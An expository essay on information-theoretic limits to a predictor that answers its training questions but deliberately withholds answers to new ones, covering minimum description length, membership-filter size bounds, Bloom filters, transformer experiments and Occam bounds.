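# Can a compressed predictor recognise its training questions and withhold answers to new ones?

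## Predictors, code length and what it means to withhold

In supervised machine learning, a training procedure takes questions with known answers and produces a program that answers questions of the same kind. Engineers usually want the program to do well on questions outside the training set, and a large body of theory deals with when it will. Less attention goes to whether somebody could build a program that answers only its training questions. Such a program would correctly answer the million exam questions used to train it, for example, but withhold the answer to a new one.

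If the program can be any size, the answer is yes. A table with a million rows would do it, and so would a program that can compute the answers, given a list of the million questions and an instruction to refuse all others. But both programs are long, and the question is more interesting when length is limited. The answer then depends on how many bits it takes to tell the million questions apart from all others, and whether a predictor with a short description has room for those bits.

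Here, a predictor is a program that takes a question and returns an answer or, more generally, a probability for each possible answer. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, likewise define a model as a distribution p(y|x) over labels y given an input x. A training item is a question whose known answer the training procedure used to produce the predictor. A new item is a question the procedure did not use, drawn from the same distribution as the training items unless stated otherwise.

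### Code length

The code length of a predictor is the number of bits needed to write it down in a language fixed before seeing the data. The timing matters because, as Grünwald observes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, once the data are in, one can always design a code that describes them in as few bits as one likes. For example, the code could assign the codeword "1" to the observed sequence and no codeword to anything else. The same trick works for programs. A language designed after the exam could contain a one-bit name for "answers exactly these million questions", and withholding would then take almost no bits.

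Theorists also tend to require that a code be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can see where one description stops and the next starts. Such codes obey the Kraft inequality. In the form that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives, a prefix-free code with lengths L₁, L₂, … exists if and only if

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1.

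A program with a description of L bits or fewer uses up at least 2^(−L) of that total, so at most 2^L programs can have one. For example, no language has more than 1,024 programs of ten bits or fewer. Nannen (2010) makes a similar count for strings in *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length*, showing that fewer than 0.1% of the strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The Occam bound also depends on this scarcity. It is a theorem that limits the error that any short program that fits many training items can have on new items.

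If two people choose different general-purpose languages, their code lengths for the same string differ by at most a constant. Nannen explains that this constant is the length of an implementation of one machine on the other, and that it does not depend on the string. For example, if a Python interpreter written in C takes c bits, anyone can turn a Python program into a C program by putting the interpreter in front of it, so a string's shortest description in C is at most c bits longer than its shortest description in Python.

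That is reassuring for a predictor whose description runs to billions of bits, but much less so for small cases. Grünwald warns that for small samples the result has little force and the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that the constants become large in comparisons with specialised methods that exploit background information. They propose giving every program access to all the information its user already has, and counting only what the program adds. This seems sensible for most purposes, but if that information included the exam paper, a program could recognise the exam questions with almost no added code. The reference language therefore has to exclude the training set.

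### Minimum description length

Minimum description length (MDL) is the rule of preferring the predictor that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data's labels. It has two forms, both easiest to explain with a sender and a receiver. Both have the questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible.

In the two-part code, the sender transmits a predictor H and then whatever the receiver needs to correct its answers. The total length is L(H) + L(D|H), where D is the correct answers. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, study the ideal version, in which both terms are the lengths of the shortest possible programs (no general method can compute these). With a trivial H, the sender has to spell out every answer. A more elaborate H takes longer to describe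 but may leave fewer answers to correct, so the rule is to choose the H that minimises the total.

In the sequential code, which statisticians call prequential, sender and receiver agree on a training procedure, both run it on the answers sent so far, and use the resulting predictor to encode the next answer. The sender therefore never has to transmit the predictor. An answer to which the predictor gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) describes the total code length as the area under a learning curve, which is smaller when the procedure learns faster.

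Suppose an exam has ten true-or-false questions, and the answer is "false" for the seventh and "true" for the other nine. Listing the answers takes 10 bits. A two-part code can use one bit to specify either the predictor "always true" or the predictor "always false". The sender then states the number of exceptions, from zero to ten, in log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits, and the position of the single exception in log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The total is 7.78 bits.

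The sequential code uses Laplace's rule, under which the probability that the next answer is "true", after n answers of which k were "true", is (k+1)/(n+2). The first answer has probability 1/2 and takes 1 bit, the second has probability 2/3 and takes 0.58 bits, and the sixth takes only 0.22 bits. The seventh answer is "false", which has probability 1/8, so it takes 3 bits. The remaining three take just under one bit in total, which brings the full code length to 6.78 bits.

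The two totals differ by exactly one bit because "always true, with one exception" and "always false, with nine exceptions" describe the same answers, and this two-part code includes both descriptions when one would do. Grünwald notes the same kind of waste in more elaborate two-part codes.

For neural networks, the gap between two-part and sequential codes is enormous. Blier and Ollivier used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Sending its 60,000 training labels without a model takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code that writes each weight of a good network in 32 bits needs more than 8.6 million bits, far worse than using no network. Their best sequential code needed 4,100 bits, and the network behind it classified 99.5% of test images correctly. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, and Blier and Ollivier use a counting argument to show that the chance of any given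 code saving more than 11 of the 199,000 bits is below one in a thousand.

The figure of 4,100 bits leaves out part of the network's code length. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a full count must also include the length of the training procedure, which is a modest correction. A more serious omission is the information about which images were in the training set. The receiver can rerun the training and get the same network, but only if they already hold the 60,000 images, so the 4,100 bits don't include the information a program would need to recognise those images. A short sequential code is therefore good evidence that a network has found a rule for the labels, but no evidence that it lacks a list of its training images.

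In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) refine this approach by subtracting the code length of the labels under the final predictor from their sequential code length. They treat the remainder, the regret, as the model's share of the bits. (In the ten-question exam, Laplace's rule gives "true" a probability of 10/12 once it has all ten answers. Coding the answers with that fixed probability takes 4.95 bits, so the regret is 1.83 bits.) For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, they prove that the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under the distribution over weights that the training procedure induces. On two image sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret also tracked the gap between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9. The proof has the same limit as the earlier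 work, because it also takes the training inputs as given.

### The withholding predictor

A withholding predictor answers its training items correctly but declines to answer new ones or deliberately gets them wrong. It combines a membership test with an answering part. If the test classifies a question as a training item, the predictor returns what the answering part computes; otherwise it returns a refusal or a wrong answer. The test need not be perfect. The withholding rate w is the share of new items on which the predictor withholds, and the false-positive rate ε = 1 − w is the share that the test wrongly classifies as training items. Membership filters are compact data structures for such tests.

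Ebtekar and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, although they use it to make a point about inductive bias and do not discuss withholding. Let questions and answers be whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and let the training items be 4, 8 and 11, each with itself as the answer. Two candidates are

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the functions agree there. Because 19 is prime, the product is nonzero everywhere else, so f₂ differs from f₁ on all sixteen new items; for instance, f₂(0) is 9. If f₁ is the true rule, f₂ is a withholding predictor of the kind that deliberately fails, with w = 1. The three observations give no evidence against f₂, and 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, agree with them.

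The length of f₂ does count against it. Its formula contains the three training inputs, and there are 969 ways to choose three inputs out of nineteen, so specifying the right ones takes about ten bits on top of the rule f₁. Multiplying the formula out gives x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which no longer shows the list, but anyone who has both functions can recover it by finding the inputs on which they agree. The two parts of a withholding predictor therefore need not be in separate places in the program. Ebtekar and colleagues also remark that a simple learner can settle on f₁ after one example, whereas no accessible method singles out f₂ before seeing all three, because the method would already have to contain the equivalent of those examples.

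Under MDL, the predictor without the membership test is the better compression of the two. The test adds bits to the predictor and corrects no training label, so it makes the total description longer. This comparison does not show whether an actual training procedure would find the better compression.

Several other kinds of failure look like withholding. Suppose the new question is 17 × 24. A withholding predictor contains a working multiplication routine that would return 408 if the membership test did not block it. A program that stores the training answers and prints a random number for anything else is guessing. A program whose routine drops a carry and returns 388 is wrong, even if the fault never showed on the training items. A lookup table, which stores the training answers without any rule that produces them, might respond to every unlisted question with "unknown", which is accurate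 because the table has no way to compute the answer.

The refusing table and the refusing multiplier could give identical output on every question anyone asks. But if an engineer removes the membership test from the multiplier, it gives the right answers it had withheld, and no equivalent change to the table would do this. Whether a program is withholding answers therefore depends partly on how it works inside, and a record of its answers cannot establish it alone.

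### Detecting a training item

"Detect" can mean three things. First, it can mean that an outsider who holds the weights can tell which items were in the training set. Yang and colleagues describe a measure of this from earlier work. A random selector assigns half of a pool of 2n items to training and half to a reserve, and the measure is how much the trained weights reveal about the assignment. Second, it can mean that the predictor's internal state differs between training items and new ones, for example in how strongly it favours one answer. Third, it can mean that the predictor acts on this difference, so that its answer to a question depends on whether the question was in the training set.

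To withhold answers to new questions, a predictor must respond to them differently than to its training questions. This requires an internal difference, and an outsider can use it to tell the two kinds apart by asking questions and noting which ones get an answer. But an outsider may be able to tell them apart even if the predictor does not. The outsider may have days of computing time and a second network for comparison, while the predictor has only one question and whatever its own program computes in response. An internal difference may also have no effect on the output. So showing that researchers can pick out training items from a network's weights does not establish whether the network itself does so.

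A predictor can sometimes tell training questions from new ones by a property of the questions themselves. If every training question carries a date before 2020 and every new one a later date, a program can separate them with one comparison. Such a property is a cue, and the number of bits needed to check for it does not grow with the number of training questions. No such cue is available when new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

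Fitting may also leave a trace in the predictor even if nobody put a list there. Blier and Ollivier interpret the sequential code length minus the final loss as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data. Such a trace does not necessarily help with recognition. After the ten-question exam, Laplace's rule retains two counts, nine "true" and one "false". Those counts carry information about the training answers but not about which questions were on the paper, so the rule treats an eleventh question exactly as it would treat the third. To support withholding, a trace has to concern individual items, and the predictor has to be able to read it while running. If training leaves such a trace anyway, the extra program needed to act on it might be short.

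Without a cue or a usable trace, the program has to store a list, as f₂ does, and the list must cover each additional training item.

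## How many bits it takes to recognise a training set

The length of that list depends mostly on how often the predictor may mistake a new question for an old one. A few bits per question are enough for questions of any length if occasional mistakes are allowed, but ruling out mistakes entirely takes more bits the longer the questions are.

### Recognition without errors

The universe is the set of all questions anyone could ask. Suppose it contains u questions, of which n are training items. Each program accepts exactly one set of questions, so every possible training set needs its own program. There are C(u, n) ways to choose n questions out of u, and at most 2^L programs can be described in L bits or fewer. Some training sets therefore need a program of at least log₂ C(u, n) bits. *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters* (Rae, Bartunov and Lillicrap, 2019) gives the same minimum for exact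 membership tests. In the arithmetic modulo 19, there were 969 ways to choose three inputs, which gave a minimum of about ten bits.

When the universe is much larger than the training set, the minimum is close to n × (log₂(u/n) + 1.44) bits. Longer questions raise this minimum because they make the universe larger. For a million questions of 1,000 random bits each, the minimum is about 981 bits per question, or 123 megabytes in total. Writing the questions out in full would take only slightly more space, and the small saving comes from not recording their order.

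### Recognition with some errors

*Exact and Approximate Membership Testers* (Carter et al., 1978) also considers approximate testers, which must accept every item in the set but may accept a small fraction ε of everything else. A withholding predictor is such a tester. The paper shows that in a large universe such a tester needs at least about n × log₂(1/ε) bits.

The proof is another count, and Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008), in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, give a short version. To serve a particular training set, a program must accept its n items and at most a share ε of the other u − n questions. It therefore accepts at most a = n + ε(u − n) questions in all. A collection of a questions contains C(a, n) sets of size n, so one program can serve at most that many training sets. To serve all C(u, n) of them takes at least

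C(u, n) / C(a, n) ≥ (u/a)^n

different programs. In a very large universe a is close to εu, so the right-hand side is close to (1/ε)^n, and giving that many programs different descriptions takes n × log₂(1/ε) bits. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh show that once u exceeds n²/ε, the true minimum falls short of this by at most a constant number of bits.

In the modulo-19 example, if the predictor may answer four of the sixteen new items (ε = 1/4), it accepts seven numbers in total, which contain 35 sets of three. Since 969/35 is 27.7, at least 28 programs are necessary. Five bits are enough to number 28 programs, which is half as many bits as exact recognition needs.

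The argument counts whole programs, so it does not matter whether the list is separate or spread over a network's weights. Nor does the bound hold only for a few awkward training sets. In a very large universe each program serves a fraction of about ε^n of all possible sets, so all the programs at least ten bits shorter than the bound together serve only about one set in a thousand. If the training set is a random sample, a withholding predictor almost certainly needs the full length, give or take a few bits. (The Occam bound uses the same kind of count to show that a short program cannot withhold much.)

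The length of the questions doesn't affect the result because u cancels in the division. Longer questions make more training sets possible, but a program that accepts 1% of the universe then serves more of them, by the same factor. In practice, a program can use a hash function, a fixed routine that turns an input of any length into a short string of random-looking bits, called a fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint. The program stores information about the fingerprints and discards the questions. A new question is accepted if its fingerprint happens to match, which is rarer with longer fingerprints. Rae and colleagues compare the 6.6 bits per item needed at a 1% error rate with the 108 kilobytes of an average compressed ImageNet image.

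The hash function itself has a code length, but most of the theory leaves this out by assuming a perfectly random function is available. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh show how to replace it with stored functions whose total size grows more slowly than n, so they add almost no bits per item for a large training set.

### Bloom filters and the price per question

Burton Bloom published the best-known membership filter in 1970. It consists of an array of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions that each assign a question to one position in the array. To store a question, the program sets its k positions to 1. To test a question, the program checks whether all k of its positions are 1, and accepts it if they are. It always accepts a stored question, but accepts a new one only if the stored questions happen to have set all of its positions.

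Mitzenmacher (2019) explains in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* that after n questions, about 1 − e^(−kn/m) of the filter's m positions hold a 1. The filter uses its space best when this share is one half, which requires m = kn/ln 2, or about 1.44kn. A new question then passes with probability (1/2)^k. Setting this probability equal to ε gives k = log₂(1/ε) and a total of about 1.44n × log₂(1/ε) bits, 44% more than the minimum.

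| False-positive rate ε | Withholding rate w | Minimum bits per item | Bloom filter, bits per item | Minimum for a million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 125 kB |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 415 kB |
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 | 9.6 | 830 kB |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 10.0 | 14.4 | 1,246 kB |

A predictor that answers a million exam questions and withholds answers to 99% of new ones needs about 6.6 million bits, or 830 kilobytes, to recognise the exam questions. A Bloom filter would take 1.2 megabytes. Both sizes are small compared with a large neural network, but a routine for multiplying whole numbers may take only a few hundred bytes, and adding the membership test would make it more than a thousand times longer. Withholding answers to only one new question in ten would still take 0.15 bits per exam question, or 19 kilobytes in total.

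The same formula limits how often a predictor with fixed spare storage can withhold answers to new questions. If it has R spare bits and must answer all n training items, it can withhold on at most about 1 − 2^(−R/n) of new questions. With 125 kilobytes (one million bits) to spare, this limit is about half after training on one million items, 7% after ten million, and 0.7% after a hundred million.

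Better filters remove most of the 44% overhead. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh use a table with slightly more than n cells, each as long as a fingerprint. Hash functions assign every question to a few cells. The program fills the table by solving a system of linear equations, one per stored question, so that combining a stored question's cells with exclusive-or gives its fingerprint. A new question's cells give its fingerprint only by chance, with probability ε. With four cells per question, the table needs only about 3.4% more space than the minimum, and with five, about 1.1%. Filters that must also allow insertions and deletions cannot get this close. Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou (2025) prove in *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* that at low error rates such filters need a further 1.44 bits per item. A finished predictor has a fixed training set, so it can use the smaller filter.

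The table can also store answers, which take less space than recognising the questions, at least when the answers are short. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh give the example of a structure that separates girls' names from boys' names in a list of n names and may return anything for a name not on the list. It needs barely more than n bits and does not store the names. A table of true-or-false answers to a million exam questions could similarly take about 125 kilobytes, but it would also return "true" or "false" for new questions. Making it reject 99% of those would add 830 kilobytes.

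### Testers that give a confidence score

A filter outputs yes or no, but a neural network usually outputs a degree of confidence, and it may fail on some of its training items. Guo and Li (2026) extend the theory to cover both differences in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, a paper on why language models confidently state false facts. They treat known facts as members of a set and all other plausible claims as non-members. Here, the members correspond to training items and the non-members to new items.

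Their membership tester has two routines. One reads the list of members and writes a memory state, just as training sets a network's weights. The other reads a query and the memory state, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the query is to be a member. Memory use is measured as the number of bits of information the memory state carries about which items are members. This number can be far smaller than the size of the weight file, because most of the file may encode other things.

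Let P be the distribution of scores on members and Q the distribution on non-members. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible scores x. Guo and Li prove that, when the set is large and its members are a vanishing share of the universe, the memory needed per member is the smallest KL divergence that any pair P and Q can have while keeping the errors within the permitted limits. No tester can do better, and some testers get arbitrarily close.

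Without any stored information, members would get scores from Q, as non-members do. The divergence is the number of bits per member needed to give them scores from P instead. A Bloom-type filter returns 1 on every member and on a fraction ε of non-members, so the sum has a single term, log₂(1/ε), which is the bound of Carter and colleagues.

The theorem also covers predictors that fail on some training items. If a tester may miss 10% of members and accept 1% of non-members, the formula gives 5.5 bits per member instead of 6.6. Leaving out a random tenth of the list would reduce the figure only to 6.0 bits, and the further reduction comes from the freedom to choose which items to leave out. False acceptances are much harder to eliminate. If the tester must recognise some fixed share of members and never accept a non-member, the divergence is infinite, however small that share is. In a finite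 universe, the number of bits per member is finite but grows with the size of the universe, as it does for exact recognition.

Guo and Li then consider a tester that has too little memory and whose errors are measured by log-loss, a common training objective for classifiers. A score of x gives a loss of −ln x on a member and −ln(1 − x) on a non-member. They prove that the unique optimal tester forgets no members: it gives every member the same score x\*, gives a share q of non-members that score too, and gives all other non-members 0. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per member. With two bits per member, for example, the tester accepts a quarter of non-members, and with five bits about 3%.

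If a non-member gets a score that no member gets, the tester has told it apart from the members and may as well give it 0. The tester cannot distinguish the remaining non-members from members, so it must give them the members' score. Any cut-off on the score that removes these errors therefore also rejects every member.

The shared score depends on the weights in the objective. If members and non-members count equally, the best value of x\* is 1/(1 + q), or 0.8 when q is a quarter. If non-members counted in proportion to their true numbers in a vast universe, the shared score would be close to 0. The share q, which limits withholding, depends only on the memory. A predictor short of memory that follows this optimum would give the same score to all its training questions and to some new ones.

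### Experiments with trained networks

To see whether trained networks behave like this, Guo and Li drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters (the members) and trained two-layer transformers to tell them from other random strings. They used networks with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters. Every training step used all the members and an equal number of fresh non-members, and they varied how heavily the objective weighted errors on members. They then tested each network on all the members and on 200,000 non-members.

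Most non-members scored near 0, but some scored as high as members, as the theorem predicts. This pattern was clearest when the members' scores were tightly bunched. With a low weight on members, the scores of both groups spread out, unlike in the optimum. A higher weight improved recall but also gave more non-members high scores. The KL divergence between the two measured score distributions was about 12% above the minimum for the losses the networks achieved. The networks stored roughly two bits per parameter, which agrees with earlier measurements of capacity.

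In further runs, Guo and Li kept the number of members fixed and shrank the universe, so that members made up 0.3%, 3% or 30% of it. At 0.3%, with equal weights, the network used 1.81 bits per member against a minimum of 1.61. A tester with 1.61 bits per member accepts about a third of non-members, so these networks were far from recognising their training sets reliably. The networks used 12% to 20% more bits than the minimum when members made up 0.3% or 3% of the universe, and 40% to 45% more when members made up 30%.

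In the other experiment, Guo and Li froze Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters, and trained small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA. The matrices had about 104,000 or 209,000 parameters. One task was to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. The other was to recognise 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, among false ones with realistic opening digits and valid check digits. Over twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum, and the real ISBNs took no fewer bits to recognise than the random numbers. The model may well have learned the format of ISBNs during pretraining, but the false ones had the same format. The add-on matrices stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, about a tenth of what the small transformers stored.

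These results support the theorem for random facts in a large universe, which is the case it assumes. Exam questions aren't random strings, but the theory still applies if engineers draw the training questions at random from a large pool, because the selection is then random. The ISBN runs come close to this situation. The experiments are less informative about ordinary training, because the networks received explicit labels for members and non-members and were trained to recognise members. A network trained only to answer its training questions gets no such labels. Studies of refusal in language models address whether such a network learns to recognise those questions anyway.

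### When the set has structure

The bound of n × log₂(1/ε) bits holds for almost all training sets, but some sets have short descriptions. Suppose engineers put a question into the training set whenever its hash under a secret 128-bit key is even, and all new questions have odd hashes. The training set would look random, but a program containing the key could recognise it without error in 128 bits plus the length of the hash routine. A training procedure given only the questions would be very unlikely to find the key, and so to produce this program.

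Other kinds of structure are easier to find. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2018), Kraska and colleagues proposed replacing part of a Bloom filter with a neural network trained to separate members from a sample of non-members. The system accepts any query that the network scores above a threshold, and a smaller backup Bloom filter holds the members the network misses. Rae and colleagues report that this used 36% less space than an ordinary Bloom filter on a set of text strings.

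Mitzenmacher, who formalised the idea, gives an example using whole numbers below one million. The set has 500 random members between 1,000 and 2,000, and 500 more from elsewhere. A classifier that accepts everything between 1,000 and 2,000 needs to store only the two end points, which takes about 40 bits, and leaves 500 members for the backup filter. If queries are spread evenly over the million numbers, the classifier wrongly accepts about one in 2,000. For a total false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier and backup filter together need at least about 5,500 bits, whereas a filter for all 1,000 members needs about 10,000.

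The number of bits a classifier saves depends on the queries as well as on the set. If every query lies between 1,000 and 2,000, the classifier accepts all of them and is useless. An ordinary Bloom filter doesn't have this problem, because its false-positive rate is the same for any queries chosen independently of its hash functions. Mitzenmacher warns that queries may well resemble the members in security applications, for instance. If new exam questions come from the same source as the old ones, the classifier can't tell them apart, so the backup filter needs as many bits as an ordinary Bloom filter.

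Rae and colleagues found the same dependence with a network trained to store a new set after seeing it once. When nothing distinguished members from queries, the network learned a method similar to a Bloom filter. On a database task with a lot of structure, it needed about a thirtieth of the space of a Bloom filter. Their comparison counts the memory written for each set and a backup filter, but not the network's weights. Leaving out the weights is reasonable if thousands of databases share one network, but a single predictor's code length should include them. Mitzenmacher likewise counts the learned function when he works out whether a learned filter saves space.

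### Lists outside the predictor

A predictor can avoid storing the list if it can look it up elsewhere. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind, built to stop language models from copying their training text. The system stores sequences of words and word fragments from the training data in a Bloom filter. Before the model adds the next fragment to its output, the system checks whether this would complete a stored sequence, and if so it picks another fragment. For the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection, the filter took 1.6 gigabytes when it held mainly sequences that occur more than once, and would have taken 40.5 gigabytes if it had held every ten-fragment sequence.

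The same kind of filter could determine which questions a predictor answers. It would not enlarge the file with the model's weights, so a researcher who measured only that file would conclude that the predictor had no room for a list. But the model and the filter withhold answers together, so the code length has to include both. Guo and Li make the related point that the memory in the weights is no longer the limit for language models that consult external documents. A search engine or database that contains the training questions would also serve as a list, so the code length has to include it if the predictor can query it while answering.

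## Why a short program that answers every training question answers most new ones

In arithmetic modulo 19, the function f₂ is right on 4, 8 and 11 and wrong on the other sixteen numbers. If an examiner picks three numbers at random, allowing repeats, the chance that f₂ passes by getting all three right is (3/19)³, or about one in 254. Someone who chooses a function after seeing the exam has a better chance of passing than someone who chose f₂ beforehand, but only if the language has enough functions to choose from. At most sixteen programs have descriptions of four bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them is wrong on sixteen numbers and still passes is at most 16 in 254, or about 6%.

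The Occam bound, the general form of this argument, comes from *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987), a paper on when learning from examples is possible.

### From one program to all short programs

Take a program that withholds on a share w of questions, and fix it before anyone draws the training set. It answers a random question correctly with probability at most 1 − w, so it answers n independent questions correctly with probability at most (1 − w)^n. At most 2^L programs have L bits or fewer. The chance that at least one of them withholds on a share w or more and still answers all n training questions is no larger than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 2^L × (1 − w)^n. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and taking logarithms gives

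n × log₂(1/(1 − w)) ≤ L + log₂(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds for every program of at most L bits that answers all n training questions. Reducing δ to one in a million adds only 20 bits to the right-hand side. The limit holds however the program was found, even if an engineer searched every short program for the one that withholds the most answers.

Blumer and colleagues' result limits errors of any kind, so it applies to withholding if a refusal counts as an error. The limit then covers refusals, deliberate mistakes and honest mistakes together, and the program must answer all other questions correctly.

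A program of one million bits has the same ceilings as a filter with a million spare bits. With one million training questions, it can leave at most 50% of new questions without a correct answer. With 100 million, the ceiling falls to 0.7%, so the program must answer at least 99.3% of new questions correctly. With 100,000, the ceiling is 99.9%, so the bound is almost no constraint.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives the more common form of the bound, in which the error is at most (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. This is nearly the same as the logarithmic form when n is much larger than L, and both give 0.7% at 100 million questions. At one million questions, though, the common form gives 69% and the logarithmic form gives 50%. At 100,000, the common form gives 693%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The logarithmic form is better for studying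 withholding, because the interesting cases include high withholding rates.

Blumer and colleagues also let the program grow with the training set. As Epstein (2022) explains in *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers*, their "Occam algorithm" must return a program that fits all m examples and whose length grows no faster than m^β, for some β below 1. A program that withholds answers to a fixed share of new questions needs a fixed number of bits per training question, so its length grows in proportion to m and eventually exceeds this limit. For example, if the program may have 1,000 × √m bits, the ceiling on the share withheld is 50% at a million training questions and 6.7% at 100 million, even though the program can be ten times longer.

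*On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) describes a partial converse that Board and Pitt proved in 1990. It applies to families of rules where adding a list of exceptions to any rule gives another rule in the family. If such a family is learnable in the usual sense, meaning that enough examples reliably bring the error as low as desired, then an Occam algorithm exists for it. So, at least for these families, compressing the training set and doing well on new questions are closely linked in both directions.

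### The same count as for a membership filter

The false-positive rate ε is 1 − w, so the left-hand side of the bound is n × log₂(1/ε), which is also the minimum size of a membership filter. The two match because both proofs use the quantity ε^n. In the filter proof, a program that accepts a share ε of a very large universe accepts every question in a fraction ε^n of all possible training sets. In the Occam proof, ε^n is the probability that a program answering a share ε of questions answers every question in a random training set. The fraction equals the probability when all training sets are equally likely.

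So a predictor that withholds must be long enough to contain a filter, to within the few bits for δ. This follows from the two results together, and it needs the premises of both. The Occam bound is more general in one respect, because it doesn't require all questions to be equally likely. Each question counts towards w in proportion to how often it comes up.

The bound is looser than it needs to be because it treats all L bits as if they could go towards recognition, when some of them have to compute the answers. Suppose engineers choose a 900,000-bit answering routine before drawing the training questions, and the finished program adds at most 100,000 bits. Only 2^100,000 such programs exist, so with a million questions the same argument lowers the ceiling from 50% to 6.7%. The routine has to be fixed beforehand because otherwise the choice of routine could itself carry information about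 the training set.

*Shortest Program Interpolation Learning* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) gives an example of a program that reaches the ceiling. Every question has the correct answer 0. A perverse training procedure goes through a numbered list of random functions, each of which returns 1 on half of all questions, until it finds one that returns 0 on all n training questions. It then outputs that function's number. About one function in 2^n passes, so the number takes about n bits, and the function is wrong on half of all new questions. If 1 stands for a refusal, the program is a membership filter of minimum size with ε = 1/2.

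The search is infeasible, since a million questions would mean trying around 2^1,000,000 functions, but it is also unnecessary. The best filters for a fixed set come within a few percent of the minimum size, so an ordinary multiplication routine with such a filter attached would withhold nearly as many answers as the bound allows for a program of that length.

Manoj and Srebro also prove a version that replaces length with information. For any training procedure whose programs always fit the training set,

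log₂(1/(1 − average error)) ≤ I/n ≤ average length/n,

where I is the number of bits of information that the program carries about its training set. The proof imagines someone who has the program and wants to guess the training questions. They can cross off every question on which the program fails, because none of those can have been in the training set. Crossing off a share w of the distribution yields log₂(1/(1 − w)) bits about each training question, and because the draws are independent, these amounts add up over all n of them.

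This version matters for large programs. A 100-gigabyte program finished before the training questions were drawn has no information about them. If it reliably answers any training set, it cannot be withholding answers to new questions, however much room it has for a list. The amount of information a program retains about its particular training set limits how much it can withhold, and the program's length is only an upper limit on that information.

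### What the bound assumes

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) describes the setting of these theorems as constrained, with noiseless samples drawn independently from one distribution. The samples in real training sets are often not independent. Suppose engineers write 10,000 questions and reword each of them in 100 ways. They have a million training questions but only 10,000 independent draws, and a program that can match each rewording to its original needs to recognise only 10,000 questions. A million-bit program then has 100 bits for each original, and the ceiling rises from 50% to practically 100%. Similarly, the bound does not apply to the set that engineers selected with a secret 128-bit key, because a single key determined which questions went in.

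The bound also limits only the average withholding rate over the distribution that produced the training questions. It does not limit withholding on questions from elsewhere, or on a rare kind of question within the distribution. For example, a kind that makes up one in a billion questions has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100 million training questions. If it is absent, a short program could refuse every question of that kind and still answer every training question.

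The language must be fixed before anyone draws the questions, but it does not have to favour programs that people find simple. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), a note on how these proofs work, illustrates this with a deliberately odd example. It numbers all classification rules and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than n. Most of these rules are enormous programs. If n is one million, there are only about 78,000 such primes, so a language could give each rule a 17-bit name. If one of these rules fits a million training questions, it fails on at most about 0.003% of new ones, except with a probability of one in a million. The note concludes that the proof depends on how few short descriptions there are, rather than on the simplicity of the rules.

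This is useful when engineers train a language model in two stages. If they finish the first stage before drawing the questions for the second, the language may include the entire first-stage model without adding to the program's length, and only the later changes count. The smaller add-on matrices that Guo and Li trained had about 104,000 parameters, or 1.7 million bits at 16 bits each. Suppose engineers trained matrices of that size on ten million fresh questions, and the combined model answered all of them. It could then withhold answers to at most 11% of new questions from the same source, however large the frozen model was. This limit would not hold if the frozen model had already seen the second-stage questions, or if the model could look them up while answering, since the count has to cover the whole program and everything it consults.

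The last premise is that the program answers every training question. If it may fail on a share q of them, it has more freedom. A standard inequality for repeated independent trials replaces log₂(1/(1 − w)) in the bound with

q × log₂(q/w) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − w)),

where w is now the failure rate on new questions and is larger than q. With one bit per training question and no failures allowed, the ceiling was 50%. If the program may fail on 10% of its training questions, the ceiling is about 66%. The expression is a KL divergence, the same one that gives the memory needed by Guo and Li's testers when they may miss some members. The match between the Occam bound and the filter bound therefore survives when the predictor makes some mistakes in training. (Noisy labels raise a different problem, since fitting them takes up bits of its own.)

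### A ceiling, and no more

A program long enough to withhold answers to new questions may still give them. Adding comments to a multiplication routine can make it a thousand times longer without changing any of its answers. The extra length only raises the upper bound on how much the routine could withhold.

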